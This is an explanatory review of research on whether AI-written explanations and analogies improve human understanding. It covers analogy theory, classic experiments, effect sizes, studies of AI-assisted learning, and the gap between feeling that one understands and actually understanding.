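# Do AI-generated analogies and explanations improve human understanding?

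## What it means for an explanation to improve understanding

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain a grammar rule, a tax form or a line of code on request. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and that people of college age send nearly half of its messages. More than a quarter of those messages relate to learning. When the researchers let undergraduates use AI to study an unfamiliar topic, the students most often asked it to explain a concept. Readers tend to rate such explanations highly, but these ratings don't measure whether readers can now do anything new.

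An explanation answers a question about why something happens or how it works. Lombrozo argues in *The structure and function of explanations* that explanations fit new information into what people already believe, in a way that helps them generalize. For example, explaining a forest fire by mentioning the lightning, and not that it was a Tuesday, gives the listener some idea of what to expect in other forests.

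Many explanations use an analogy. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements. A reader carries inferences from the familiar side (the source) to the unfamiliar side (the target), and those inferences may be wrong.

### A thermostat for blood sugar

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how the body controls blood sugar, and it compares the process to a thermostat. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting on the dial, and turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off once it is warm. *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) lists the corresponding parts in the body. After a meal, sensors in the pancreas detect the glucose in the blood, the normal range is 70 to 110 milligrams per decilitre, and the liver, fat tissue and skeletal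 muscle store or release glucose to bring the level back. This kind of regulation, in which any departure from the normal range triggers a response that reduces the departure, is called homeostasis. The student finds the comparison clear and gives it 5 out of 5.

A researcher could stop there or take several other measurements. The results below are invented but plausible.

| Measurement | Example | The student's result |
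|---|---|---|
| Rating | How clear was the explanation? | 5 out of 5 |
| Recall | Which organ senses the rise in glucose after a meal? | Correct |
| New question of the same type | The text described a meal. What happens after a sugary drink? | Correct |
| New question of a new type | How does the control of glucose resemble the control of calcium? | "Hormones handle both" |
| The same test a month later | All of the above questions, without the text | About half correct |
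| Catching a wrong statement | "While blood sugar is in its normal range, the body releases no insulin." True or false? | "True", which is wrong |

Crowther and Knight (2023) pose the calcium question in *Using Test Question Templates to teach physiology core concepts* and imagine three students answering it after the same careful lecture. One names the shared parts (a set point, sensors, a control centre, organs that respond, negative feedback). Another notices that the hormones and glands differ and says only that the endocrine system deals with both. The third half-remembers the word "feedback" and guesses the wrong kind. Crowther and Knight favour questions that students have not seen before because memory and test-taking skill help less with these. Modell and colleagues add that students do not readily generalize a core concept unless a teacher gives them repeated chances to do so.

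The wrong statement about insulin is a harder case because the analogy makes it plausible. A home furnace is either fully on or off, whereas the body's control signals never stop and adjust the organs continuously by varying in strength. A student who applies the analogy directly will therefore wrongly predict that the pancreas does nothing while glucose is normal. Modell and colleagues warn that the heating comparison may create this on/off misconception, and *Development and Validation of the Homeostasis Concept Inventory* lists it among the points that confuse students. Neither work shows by experiment that thermostats cause the misconception. Modell and colleagues prefer a car's cruise control as the analogy, though they concede that no common device fully matches the control of glucose.

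*How should we teach homeostasis?* (Kuang and Naik, 2026) describes another error to test for, in which students take "steady state" to mean one fixed value, when the value fluctuates within limits. Researchers don't have to write every question themselves. *The impact of instruction on undergraduates' understanding of homeostasis* (2025) reports results from a validated test of 20 multiple-choice questions on homeostasis.

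### Understanding and the sense of having understood

Here, understanding an idea means being able to explain it, apply it to new cases, predict from it and spot errors in it, all without help. Several philosophers hold a similar view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives their example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Philosophers disagree about whether these abilities set understanding apart from ordinary knowledge. The disagreement matters little for measurement, because even sceptics such as Kareem Khalifa accept that understanding involves abilities. Strevens (2024) says in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* that a person must grasp a correct explanation, not just have it. For example, a student could recite the thermostat text word for word and still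 fail the calcium question.

Perceived insight is the reader's own sense of having understood, which researchers usually measure with a rating. The philosopher Henk de Regt argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Yet Trout, in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, observes that both scientists and laypeople treat the feeling as a cue that an explanation is correct, and traces it partly to overconfidence and hindsight bias. People can also fail to notice an improvement. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with access to AI scored higher on a test than students without it, but the two groups rated their own knowledge almost identically.

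This gap matters because of how developers build language models. A model generates an explanation one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes which ones are likely to come next, given the text so far, and the software selects one. Developers first fit the model to an enormous body of text. They then commonly tune it on preferences: people or other models compare candidate answers, and the tuning makes the preferred kind more probable. Those comparing the answers usually judge them on reading and don't take a test afterwards, so a preference is more like the student's 5 out of 5 than the calcium question.

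### Performance with help, understanding without it

Psychologists have long distinguished performance from learning. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) measure performance while a person is still acquiring a skill, and learning by long-term retention or transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge and skills over weeks, months and years. Transfer means using what was learned on a problem that differs from those practised. The distinction is sharper with AI because the AI may do part of the task. If a student answers the calcium question with the chatbot open, the answer shows assisted performance, and the student has to answer with the chatbot closed to show unassisted understanding.

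AI can improve students' performance while they use it but leave them doing worse without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarizes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which roughly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. Access improved performance during practice by 48 percent, but on a later exam without AI, the students who had had access did 17 percent worse than the control group.

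*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found a milder split in a game where players compete for 64 discs. Players with an AI assistant finished with 27.26 discs on average, against 21.52 for players without one, but showed no reliable advantage once they played alone. They still rated their success in unassisted play higher than the other players did. Among the assisted players, those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). This correlation does not prove that the AI's help harmed players, since weaker players may have relied on it more.

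Research summaries sometimes treat better task performance as evidence of learning. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) criticize a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 69 experiments with ChatGPT and similar tools. It aimed to measure "student learning" but reported a large gain, 0.7 standard deviations, in "academic performance". Yan and colleagues think the figure probably reflects immediate success on the task, and they call for tests of retention and transfer instead.

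### How to read a study

Contractor and Reyes's experiment is a useful example because it has most of the features a reader should look for. In spring 2025, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay on it. Only some of the students could use AI, and they had a GPT-4o account (now an old model) already open on the screen.

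The study randomly assigned students permission to use the AI, which makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure. If students had chosen for themselves, more of the keen or struggling ones might have ended up in one group, which could have explained any difference in scores. Only about 70 percent of the students with permission used the AI, so the headline results understate the effect on those who did.

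The control group matters just as much. Students without AI had the same introductory reading and time limit, and could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library. Their test scores rose from 30.6 to 56.3 percent correct. Almost any decent text would look effective compared with no studying at all. Some other studies compare AI with active classroom teaching or human tutors, which is a tougher comparison still.

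It also matters what students can consult during the test. Graders rated the AI group's first essays higher, but that could reflect text the AI wrote, learning, or both. So Contractor and Reyes also gave tests that banned notes, the internet and AI, and collected a second, unaided essay a week later. Some students broke the rules on the first test, more of them in the AI group, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the estimated gain roughly in half. Nobody broke the rules on the second test.

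Finally, a test given straight after reading measures much that readers will have forgotten by the next day. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) waited 24 hours before its quiz, so that participants would have a night's sleep and the quiz would measure retained knowledge rather than immediate recall. Longer delays can reverse a ranking. In a small trial of training in cardiopulmonary resuscitation, *From Scaffolding to Internalization* (2026) compared trainees who kept full visual and physical guidance throughout with trainees whose guidance was reduced as they improved. Trainees with full guidance did better immediately after training, but the other group did better thirty days later. The training involved no written explanations, so the result is relevant to the timing of tests but not to AI tutors.

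### Effect size

Studies use different tests, so researchers convert results to a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the SD.

Take ten invented students and a test marked out of 10. Five read an ordinary textbook passage and score 4, 4, 6, 8 and 8, an average of 6. Their distances from the average are −2, −2, 0, 2 and 2. The squares of these add up to 16; dividing by 4 (one fewer than the number of students) gives 4, and the square root of 4 is an SD of 2. The other five read an AI-written explanation and score 5, 5, 6, 8 and 9, an average of 6.6. So:

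effect size = (6.6 − 6.0) / 2 = 0.3 SD

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.3 SD would move a student from the middle of the control group to about the 62nd percentile. But with only five students in each group, this estimate is too imprecise to be useful evidence. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if the experiment were repeated with new students, is about 1.2 points, twice the gap.

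Whether an effect counts as large depends on what it is compared with. An old rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen is that 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, objects that effects that are small by that standard are large compared with what most real programmes achieve. He found a median effect of 0.10 SD among randomized trials in education and, as the Center for Global Development reports, proposed calling anything above 0.20 SD large.

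Contractor and Reyes found an effect that is large by Kraft's standard. The gain was 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) on the immediate test and 3.9 points (0.21 SD) a week later. The later result is less certain (p = 0.068). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 7 times in 100. The gain shrank by nearly half in points but by only a quarter in SD, because scores on the second test were less spread out, probably because it had ten questions and the first had five. Raw scores are therefore useful to find when a study reports only SDs.

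### Readers who learn and readers who check

Some people read an AI explanation to check an AI system's output rather than to learn the subject. For example, a nurse checks an AI-written leaflet before patients see it, and a programmer reviews AI-written code alongside the model's account of what the code does. Each is an overseer, meaning a person, or a model standing in for one, who must decide whether an AI system's output is right or acceptable. On the insulin question, an overseer's job is to catch the wrong statement. An explanation might expose the flaw in a bad answer, or it might make the answer sound reasonable.

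*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people judged claims more accurately with AI assistance, but the judgments they made before receiving it did not detectably improve from session to session. Their accuracy on new items immediately after using AI fell over the weeks.

So there are two questions: whether readers learn, meaning they can do more on their own afterwards, and whether people who check AI output judge it better when it comes with an explanation. The answers can differ. An overseer can rightly reject a faulty leaflet and remember nothing about insulin the next morning, and a student can learn a good deal of physiology from the thermostat analogy but miss the one false sentence in the text.

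## How analogies teach, in theory and in experiments before language models

Much of the psychological research on analogies draws on a theory called structure mapping. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) proposed that people understand an analogy by matching the relations between things, and that it matters little whether the things themselves look alike. A battery and a reservoir differ in size, shape and colour, but the comparison works because both store energy and release it to power something else.

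### Structure mapping step by step

Gentner describes a person's knowledge of a subject as a set of objects and statements about them. A statement about one object is an attribute ("the sun is hot"). A statement that links two or more objects is a relation ("the planet revolves around the sun"). Gentner calls a relation that links whole statements a higher-order relation ("the sun attracts the planet, which causes the planet to revolve around it").

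Suppose a reader learns that an atom is like the solar system. Under the theory, the reader works out what this means as follows:

1. Align the objects. The sun corresponds to the nucleus, and a planet to an electron.
2. Discard the attributes. The sun is yellow and hot, but the reader doesn't conclude that the nucleus is.
3. Match the relations. The planet revolves around the sun, so the electron revolves around the nucleus.
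4. Prefer relations that belong to a connected system. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet. Mass helps to determine which body moves around which, while temperature has no part in that system. The reader therefore keeps "more massive than" and drops "hotter than". Gentner calls this preference systematicity.
5. Carry inferences over. If the sun's pull weakened, the planet would move further away, so the reader infers that an electron would do the same if the nucleus pulled less strongly.

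In symbols, the analogy drops the attribute A(sun) and maps the relation R(sun, planet) to R(nucleus, electron). A reader may match the objects first, or may notice matching relations first and use them to work out which objects correspond.

These steps depend only on how the reader's knowledge is organized, and so they can produce false inferences as easily as true ones. The reader has to check each inference against what they already know about the target, and a beginner knows very little about it. (Physicists have since abandoned the picture of electrons in planet-like orbits, so the atom example is itself an analogy that students later have to correct.)

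Gentner reports some support for the theory. People wrote down what they thought comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" meant, and judges sorted their statements into attributes and relations. The statements contained more relations than attributes, and people rated analogies as most apt when they had written the most relational information about them. This is evidence about how people interpret analogies and which ones they find apt, but it doesn't show that they learned anything.

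### A worked example: water and electricity

Teachers often explain electric circuits by comparing them with plumbing. In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, Gentner and Gentner (1983) set out the correspondences. Pipes stand for wires, a pump or reservoir for the battery, and a narrow section of pipe for a resistor, a component that impedes the current. Water pressure stands for voltage, and the rate of flow for current. The table shows some inferences a reader might draw from the analogy.

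| What the reader believes about water | Inference about electricity | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| More pressure produces more flow | More voltage produces more current | Yes |
| A narrower pipe reduces the flow | More resistance reduces the current | Yes |
| A second reservoir stacked on the first increases the flow, but one placed beside it at the same level does not | A second battery connected end to end (in series) increases the current, but one connected side by side (in parallel) does not | Yes |
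| Two narrow sections always obstruct the flow more than one | Two resistors always reduce the current more than one | No. Two resistors in parallel let more current through than one |
| The flow weakens as it travels round the pipes | The current is weaker after the resistor than before it | No. In a single loop the current is the same everywhere |
| Water pours out of a cut pipe | Electricity pours out of a cut wire | No. The current stops |

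The false inferences have different origins. A reader who expects electricity to pour out of a cut wire is right about water but has taken the analogy too far. The errors about parallel resistors and weakening current start with a mistake about water, since two narrow pipes side by side also let more through than one. A warning about where the analogy fails would help with the cut wire, but not with a misunderstanding of how water flows.

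### Different analogies help with different questions

Gentner and Gentner wanted to know whether people reason with such analogies or only borrow their vocabulary. If people reason with them, two analogies for the same subject should produce different patterns of right and wrong answers.

The alternative to the water analogy compared electric current to a moving crowd. Resistors are gates in this analogy, and it is easy to see that two gates side by side let more people through than one. It is much harder to think of anything in a crowd that behaves like a battery. Gentner and Gentner therefore expected people who pictured water to do better on batteries, and people who pictured crowds to do better on resistors.

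In their first experiment, 36 high-school and college students who knew little physics compared the current in four circuits with the current in a simple one, then reported how they had pictured electricity. Only 15 were consistent enough to include, of whom seven had pictured flowing fluid and eight had pictured moving objects. Each group did better on the questions that suited its picture, and neither was significantly better overall. The evidence is thin because the statistic they report corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. The students also chose their own pictures, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

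In the second experiment, eighteen students learned an analogy from a one-page account of electricity as water from a pump, water from a reservoir, or a crowd of mice running a course. On questions about parallel resistors, 93 percent of answers in the mouse group put the current at or above that of a single resistor, against 63 percent in the water groups. This scoring was lenient, since the right answer is "above". On a second task that counted only "above", the figures were 71 percent for mice, 50 for the pump and 40 for the reservoir, and the difference was not significant.

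The reservoir group should have excelled at parallel batteries, but it answered only 40 percent of the questions about their voltage correctly, compared with 64 percent for the mouse group. Gentner and Gentner then found that the reservoir group had got only 35 percent of equivalent questions about water right. A plausible explanation is that the students couldn't carry over a distinction they had never grasped, though with five to seven people in a group, the exact percentages mean little. A teacher can easily act on this explanation by asking students about the source of an analogy before relying on it.

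### People often fail to notice a useful analogy

A reader may understand an analogy and still not think of it when it would help. The classic demonstration, *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), used a puzzle called the radiation problem. A doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. The best answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

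Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads are mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the explosives. The general splits the army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive at the same time. The table below combines results from several of Gick and Holyoak's experiments.

| What participants received | Proposed the converging rays |
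|---|---|
| No story | 0 of 10 |
| The story, with instructions to use it | 10 of 10 |
| The story memorized along with two unrelated ones, then a hint that one of them might help | 11 of 12 |
| The same three stories, without a hint | 3 of 15 |
| The fortress story memorized alone, without a hint | 7 of 17 |

The participants who received no hint recalled about as much of the story as those who received one, but 12 of the 15 said it had not occurred to them to use it. Pedone and colleagues (2001) summarize these experiments and others that Gick and Holyoak published in 1983. Overall, about 10 percent of participants solved the problem with no story and 30 percent with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50 percent succeeded after a hint. Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

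One explanation is that people search their memories by surface features, and a tumour problem has few of these in common with a story about a fortress. Gentner's more recent overview lists this among the main generalizations from the research, but notes that other researchers later disputed it. It would help explain why a student can follow a comparison in a text, which presents the source and target together much as the hint did, but fail to use it in an exam that presents only a new problem.

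Gick and Holyoak also found that a story can push people towards a bad answer. In one version, the general dug a tunnel under the mines. Eight of the ten people who read it suggested operating on the patient to clear a path for the rays, although the problem rules out an operation. Among the other participants, 43 percent suggested this. A good analogy can also narrow people's thinking. In another experiment, 28 percent of participants without a story thought of protecting the healthy tissue directly, for example by making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2 percent of those who had read the fortress story.

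### Comparing cases, with help

Gick and Holyoak suggested that someone who met several problems of the same kind might extract the general idea and then recognize it in new situations. Many researchers have since tested this by asking learners to compare two examples. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) pooled 57 such experiments containing 336 statistical tests. In one experiment, seventh-graders compared two ways of solving the same equation and explained why both gave the same answer, while other students studied the two solutions one at a time.

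On average, comparing cases improved learning by 0.50 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56). Some control groups studied the same cases separately, some had ordinary lessons and some studied nothing. The effect was −0.01 SD in one experiment and 1.94 SD in another. Alfieri and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tests came from the same participants and so were not independent, which probably makes the confidence interval too narrow. An earlier review, cited in *Using Similarities and Differences*, put the effect of a broader set of comparison activities in schools at 1.61 SD. The large gap between the two estimates suggests that any pooled figure depends heavily on which studies it includes.

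The differences between experiments are more useful to someone writing an explanation. Alfieri and colleagues examined 15 features and found that four reliably went with larger effects:

- the task asked learners to find similarities
- learners received the general principle after comparing the cases
- the material was perceptual
- the test came immediately

The timing of the principle is interesting because explanations commonly state it first and then illustrate it. Still, these patterns appear across experiments that also differed in other ways. And comparing two new cases is a different task from reading about a new idea through a familiar one.

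Learners also benefit when someone points out how the parts of an analogy correspond. Alfieri and colleagues describe research by Richland, Zur and Holyoak (2007), who compared teaching in different countries and concluded that analogies need supporting cues. For example, a teacher who compares an equation to a balance scale should say that the equals sign is the fulcrum and the expressions on either side are the weights. Without such cues, students may learn less, or learn something the teacher didn't intend. Richland and McDonough (2010) later found that students learned more from two related problems about combinations and permutations when they had help seeing how the problems' relations matched. They found the same with problems on proportion.

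### Misconceptions that outlast the lesson

Most of these experiments lasted a single session. In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) looked at what happens when students keep a beginner's analogy for too long. They questioned medical students about the heart, lungs and muscles and traced several common errors to analogies.

Plumbing is again the clearest example. Household pipes are rigid and carry water at steady pressure, so resistance is the only important thing that opposes the flow. Blood vessels stretch and the heart pumps in beats, and both add other kinds of opposition. The students knew that blood vessels are flexible, but they either ignored the additional effects or made them fit the plumbing analogy, for instance by assuming that stretchiness matters only because it changes a vessel's width. They did so even though most had received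 a full account of the subject.

Other analogies misled students in different ways. Students often compared a failing heart to an overstretched balloon, which matches its enlarged shape but leaves out the cause. They concluded that stretching makes the heart fail, when the heart actually enlarges because it is failing. Another common analogy compares the tiny units that produce force in a muscle fibre to a rowing crew. It conveys the pulling motion but wrongly implies that the units all pull in time and might get tangled, like oars. Spiro and colleagues describe eight ways that analogies cause such errors. Even the everyday meaning of a technical term can cause an error. Some students took "compliance", the term for a vessel's stretchiness, to mean that vessels obey orders from the nervous system.

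Spiro and colleagues did not compare these students with others who had learned without the analogies, so the errors might have arisen anyway. They accept that a simple analogy helps beginners, but object that students keep reducing the subject to the analogy even when teachers and textbooks stress its limits. As a teaching method, they propose adding further analogies, each chosen to correct a fault in an earlier one, but they do not report a trial of it.

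Gray and Holyoak (2021) are more accepting of imperfect analogies. They argue that comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen can be valuable, even though kitchens do not reproduce by dividing, if the instructor recognizes the analogy's shortcomings. The comparison strips away detail and draws attention to the most important relations. The disagreement is partly about which students each side has in mind. The kitchen analogy may be enough for a first-year student, but a future cardiologist has to learn more than a plumbing analogy can teach. A teacher who sees the same class every week can also replace an analogy later, which isn't possible with a text that a student reads once.

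### Analogies that learners make themselves

Students who invent their own analogies will probably choose a source they know, which avoids the problem Gentner and Gentner had with reservoirs, but they may choose a misleading one. Spiro and colleagues found medical students who had concluded on their own that a whole heart behaves like a single fibre of skeletal muscle, apparently because both are muscle and the textbook graphs look alike. This false comparison supported the students' mistaken belief that overstretching causes heart failure.

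Gick and Holyoak's experiments also suggest that people do not always benefit from working out the first solution themselves. They asked 45 students to solve the general's problem before the doctor's. Of the 22 who thought of sending small groups down different roads, 41 percent went on to propose converging rays, compared with 76 percent of participants in another experiment who read the general's solution. The students who worked it out had usually written down about three plans, so the useful one may not have stood out.

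*Teaching Postsecondary Students to Use Analogies as a Cognitive Learning Strategy* describes an attempt to teach students in a university biology course to write their own analogies. Students completed four online activities that explained what makes a good analogy, gave examples and asked them to write their own. One example compared the flow of electrons in photosynthesis to water passing a mill wheel. Among the 179 students in the analysis, the analogies improved during the course. Students who wrote better analogies also scored higher on a later test of analogical reasoning, after accounting for their earlier scores, but the quality of their analogies did not predict their course grades.

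The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether the training affected grades. Its sample was also stronger than the class as a whole, which left little room for improvement. Students with complete data averaged about 90 percent in the course, compared with 85 percent for those who agreed to take part but had missing data. The same article summarizes a more encouraging experiment by Hattan (2019), in which fifth- and sixth-graders learned to ask questions about a text, including how something in it resembled something in their own lives. They understood the text better than a control group did. Their training also covered three other kinds of reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of analogy.

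### Conditions for a good teaching analogy

This research suggests four conditions for an analogy to teach, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The thermostat explanation of blood sugar shows what each condition would require in practice.

The reader must understand the source, including the relation that the analogy is meant to transfer. Having a thermostat at home isn't enough, because a reader who thinks that turning up the dial makes the furnace burn hotter will carry that mistake over to the pancreas. The direct evidence for this condition comes from a handful of students in one experiment, but the condition also follows from the theory, because a reader can't transfer a relation they don't know.

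The text should also spell out the mapping. "The body works like a thermostat" leaves the reader to guess that the pancreas acts as the sensor and the liver, muscle and fat act as the furnace. This condition has the best support, from both the hint experiments and the research on classroom cues.

A good explanation identifies where the analogy is inaccurate, in this case the furnace's on/off switching. Spiro and colleagues' findings suggest that such a warning alone often fails. Adding a second analogy that is accurate on that point, such as a car's cruise control, might work better, but none of these studies tested that directly.

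Finally, the reader needs to do something with the analogy. In experiments on comparing cases, results were stronger for guided tasks with a definite question than for unguided invention. After reading about the thermostat, a student could predict what the pancreas does while blood sugar is normal and then check the answer, which would expose the on/off mistake straight away.

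## When explanations teach and when they only feel clear

The advice to do something with an analogy, not just read it, applies to all explanations. People tend to learn less from reading an explanation than they expect. They usually learn more by trying to explain the idea themselves, and they also find out how much they hadn't understood.

### How much explanations teach

In 2010, Wittwer and Renkl pooled 21 experiments in which learners studied worked examples, which are problems with the full solution written out. Adding instructional explanations, meaning ready-made explanations from a teacher or a text, improved learning by only about 0.16 SD. The explanations helped more with concepts than with procedures, and they weren't clearly better than other kinds of help, such as asking learners to explain the examples themselves. Worked examples already show learners a good deal, so the explanations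 might have added more to material that shows less.

One reason for the small effect is that a reader can follow an explanation without working anything out. Hefter, Roelle and colleagues, in *Generic preparation for upcoming explanations*, call this risk shallow processing. They designed a short computer-based course to train learners to concentrate on upcoming explanations, and tested it in two small experiments with 47 and 42 people. A teacher who is present can reduce the risk by checking what the learner has understood and adjusting the explanation.

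Learners who explain material to themselves tend to do better, a pattern psychologists call the self-explanation effect. Chi and colleagues (1989) recorded students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. The students who later solved more problems had said more about why each step followed and which principle justified it. They were also better at noticing when they did not understand something, whereas weaker students often thought they had understood. The main comparison included only eight students, and because there was no random assignment, the stronger students might already have been better at physics.

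Chi and colleagues (1994) later dealt with part of this problem by telling some students to self-explain. Fourteen eighth-graders explained each sentence of a passage about blood circulation to themselves as they read, and ten others read the passage twice. From the first test to the last, scores rose by 32 percent in the first group and 22 percent in the second. Bisra and colleagues (2018) pooled 69 similar comparisons and found an average benefit of 0.55 SD.

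That figure is more than three times Wittwer and Renkl's, but the two aren't directly comparable. Many of the self-explanation experiments compared self-explanation with unguided study, and other teaching methods sometimes work better. A prompt also directs effort towards some parts of the material and away from others. A student asked to explain why the liver stores glucose after a meal, for example, may pay less attention to the pancreas.

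Explaining something to others can also help the explainer. *Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction* (Lachner, Hoogerheide and colleagues, 2021) reports that students can benefit even when the audience is remote or fictitious and can't reply, though researchers do not yet know why.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Trying to explain something also changes how well people think they understand it. The best-known demonstration is Rozenblit and Keil's from 2002, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote out the mechanism step by step, answered a question that depended on knowing it, and read an expert's account. They also rated their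 understanding again.

People rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

Mechanisms may be special because people can know a device well without knowing what happens inside it. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that when people understand what they can observe, they wrongly assume they also understand the mechanism underneath. Anyone who has used a zip knows that pulling the slider closes it, and people can easily mistake this for knowing how the slider locks the teeth together.

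The wording of the question contributes to the problem. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" has two meanings. Someone who asks it while connecting a phone to a wireless speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. A person who rates their understanding of a speaker at 5 out of 7 may therefore be accurately answering the easier question. Consistent with this, *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) found that people rated themselves more accurately when told to think about the physical mechanism.

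Experiments at the University of Waterloo complicate the usual account further. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people also lower their ratings of their own understanding after explaining something unrelated. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a Waterloo thesis from December 2024, examined this in six experiments. Participants who had explained a helicopter or a zip then rated their understanding of speedometers lower, even though explaining those objects can't have revealed a gap in their knowledge of speedometers.

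The thesis concludes that failing to explain something temporarily shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it and also makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. In a further analysis, ChatGPT scored the written explanations. People whose explanations fell furthest short of their initial self-ratings lowered those ratings the most, but only for the things they had explained. This is consistent with part of the drop coming from finding specific gaps and the rest from a general loss of confidence.

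The illusion also depends on the experiment's design. Participants in the thesis overestimated their understanding of familiar film plots but not of common procedures. The film result contradicts earlier research. When the researcher added common procedures to a design that had produced the illusion twice, the illusion disappeared. The illusion is well established for mechanisms, but how far someone's rating drops is a poor measure of how much they had overestimated their understanding.

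### Jargon and brain scans

People may also find an explanation more satisfying because it contains words they don't understand. In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues gave readers descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by either a sound explanation or a circular one that restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans in a way that added nothing to the argument. Eighty-one people with no training in neuroscience rated the explanations from −3 to +3. Mentioning the brain raised their average rating of circular explanations from about −0.7 to about 0.2, but barely changed their rating of sound ones. Students on an introductory neuroscience course also rated circular explanations higher when they mentioned the brain, but experts did not.

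Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people to find out when and why jargon has this effect. One topic was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation in plain words was that crushing the candy can result in visible light. A longer version added jargon about colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves". A third version replaced plain words with jargon but was about as short as the original.

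The first three experiments used circular, partial and complete explanations of the same topics, with a separate group of over 700 people for each. The table gives average ratings out of 7, calculated from Cruz and Lombrozo's statistical models.

| Rating and type of explanation | Plain words | Jargon added | Jargon in place of plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying: circular | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
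| Satisfying: partial | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Satisfying: complete | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Comprehensible: circular | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Comprehensible: partial | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Comprehensible: complete | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.4 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and it never made an explanation easier to follow. Length can't be the whole reason, because the short jargon version of the circular explanations also scored higher than the plain one. Readers still rated a complete explanation in plain words higher (4.4) than a circular one with jargon (3.5).

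Cruz and Lombrozo think readers notice gaps in a circular explanation and assume that the technical terms fill them. Readers who saw jargon did report fewer gaps, and this statistically accounted for part or all of the increase in satisfaction. Jargon also made the writer seem more like an expert, but it did so for complete explanations as well as circular ones, so seeming expertise can't explain why only the circular ones became more satisfying.

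Readers also weren't learning anything from the technical terms. In two of the experiments, the terms were invented, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis" in an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases. Readers still preferred the circular explanations with jargon, including when these appeared as social media posts.

Two simple tasks reduced the appeal of jargon, but neither eliminated it. In one experiment, 1,026 people rated an explanation, tried to answer a follow-up question about it, and rated it again. For circular explanations, the advantage of jargon shrank by about 0.4 points. In another experiment, 512 people read circular explanations and then wrote their own. Their satisfaction with the jargon versions fell by 0.42 points, while their satisfaction with the plain versions rose by 0.13.

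These experiments measured opinions of explanations, and Cruz and Lombrozo acknowledge that the practical consequences are largely unknown. The results also depend on readers assuming that the jargon is genuine and relevant, so more sceptical readers might react differently.

### Smooth lectures

The jargon experiments show that satisfaction and comprehensibility can diverge, but they measured both with ratings. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, published in 2019 by Deslauriers and colleagues at Harvard, compared students' ratings with their test scores. The researchers randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to one of two kinds of class. In one, an experienced and highly rated instructor lectured and worked through problems. In the other, students tried the problems in small groups before the instructor explained them. Both used the same content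 and handouts, and the students swapped methods for a second topic.

Students scored about half a standard deviation higher on the test after active classes than after lectures, but rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower. In The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, Deslauriers said that students who hear a superstar lecturer feel they are learning but won't remember the material an hour later.

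The low ratings may reflect students' irritation with an unfamiliar format as well as their judgment of how much they had learned. In follow-up interviews, which The Hechinger Report also describes, students called the active classes "disjointed", disliked the frequent switches between group work and feedback, and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes.

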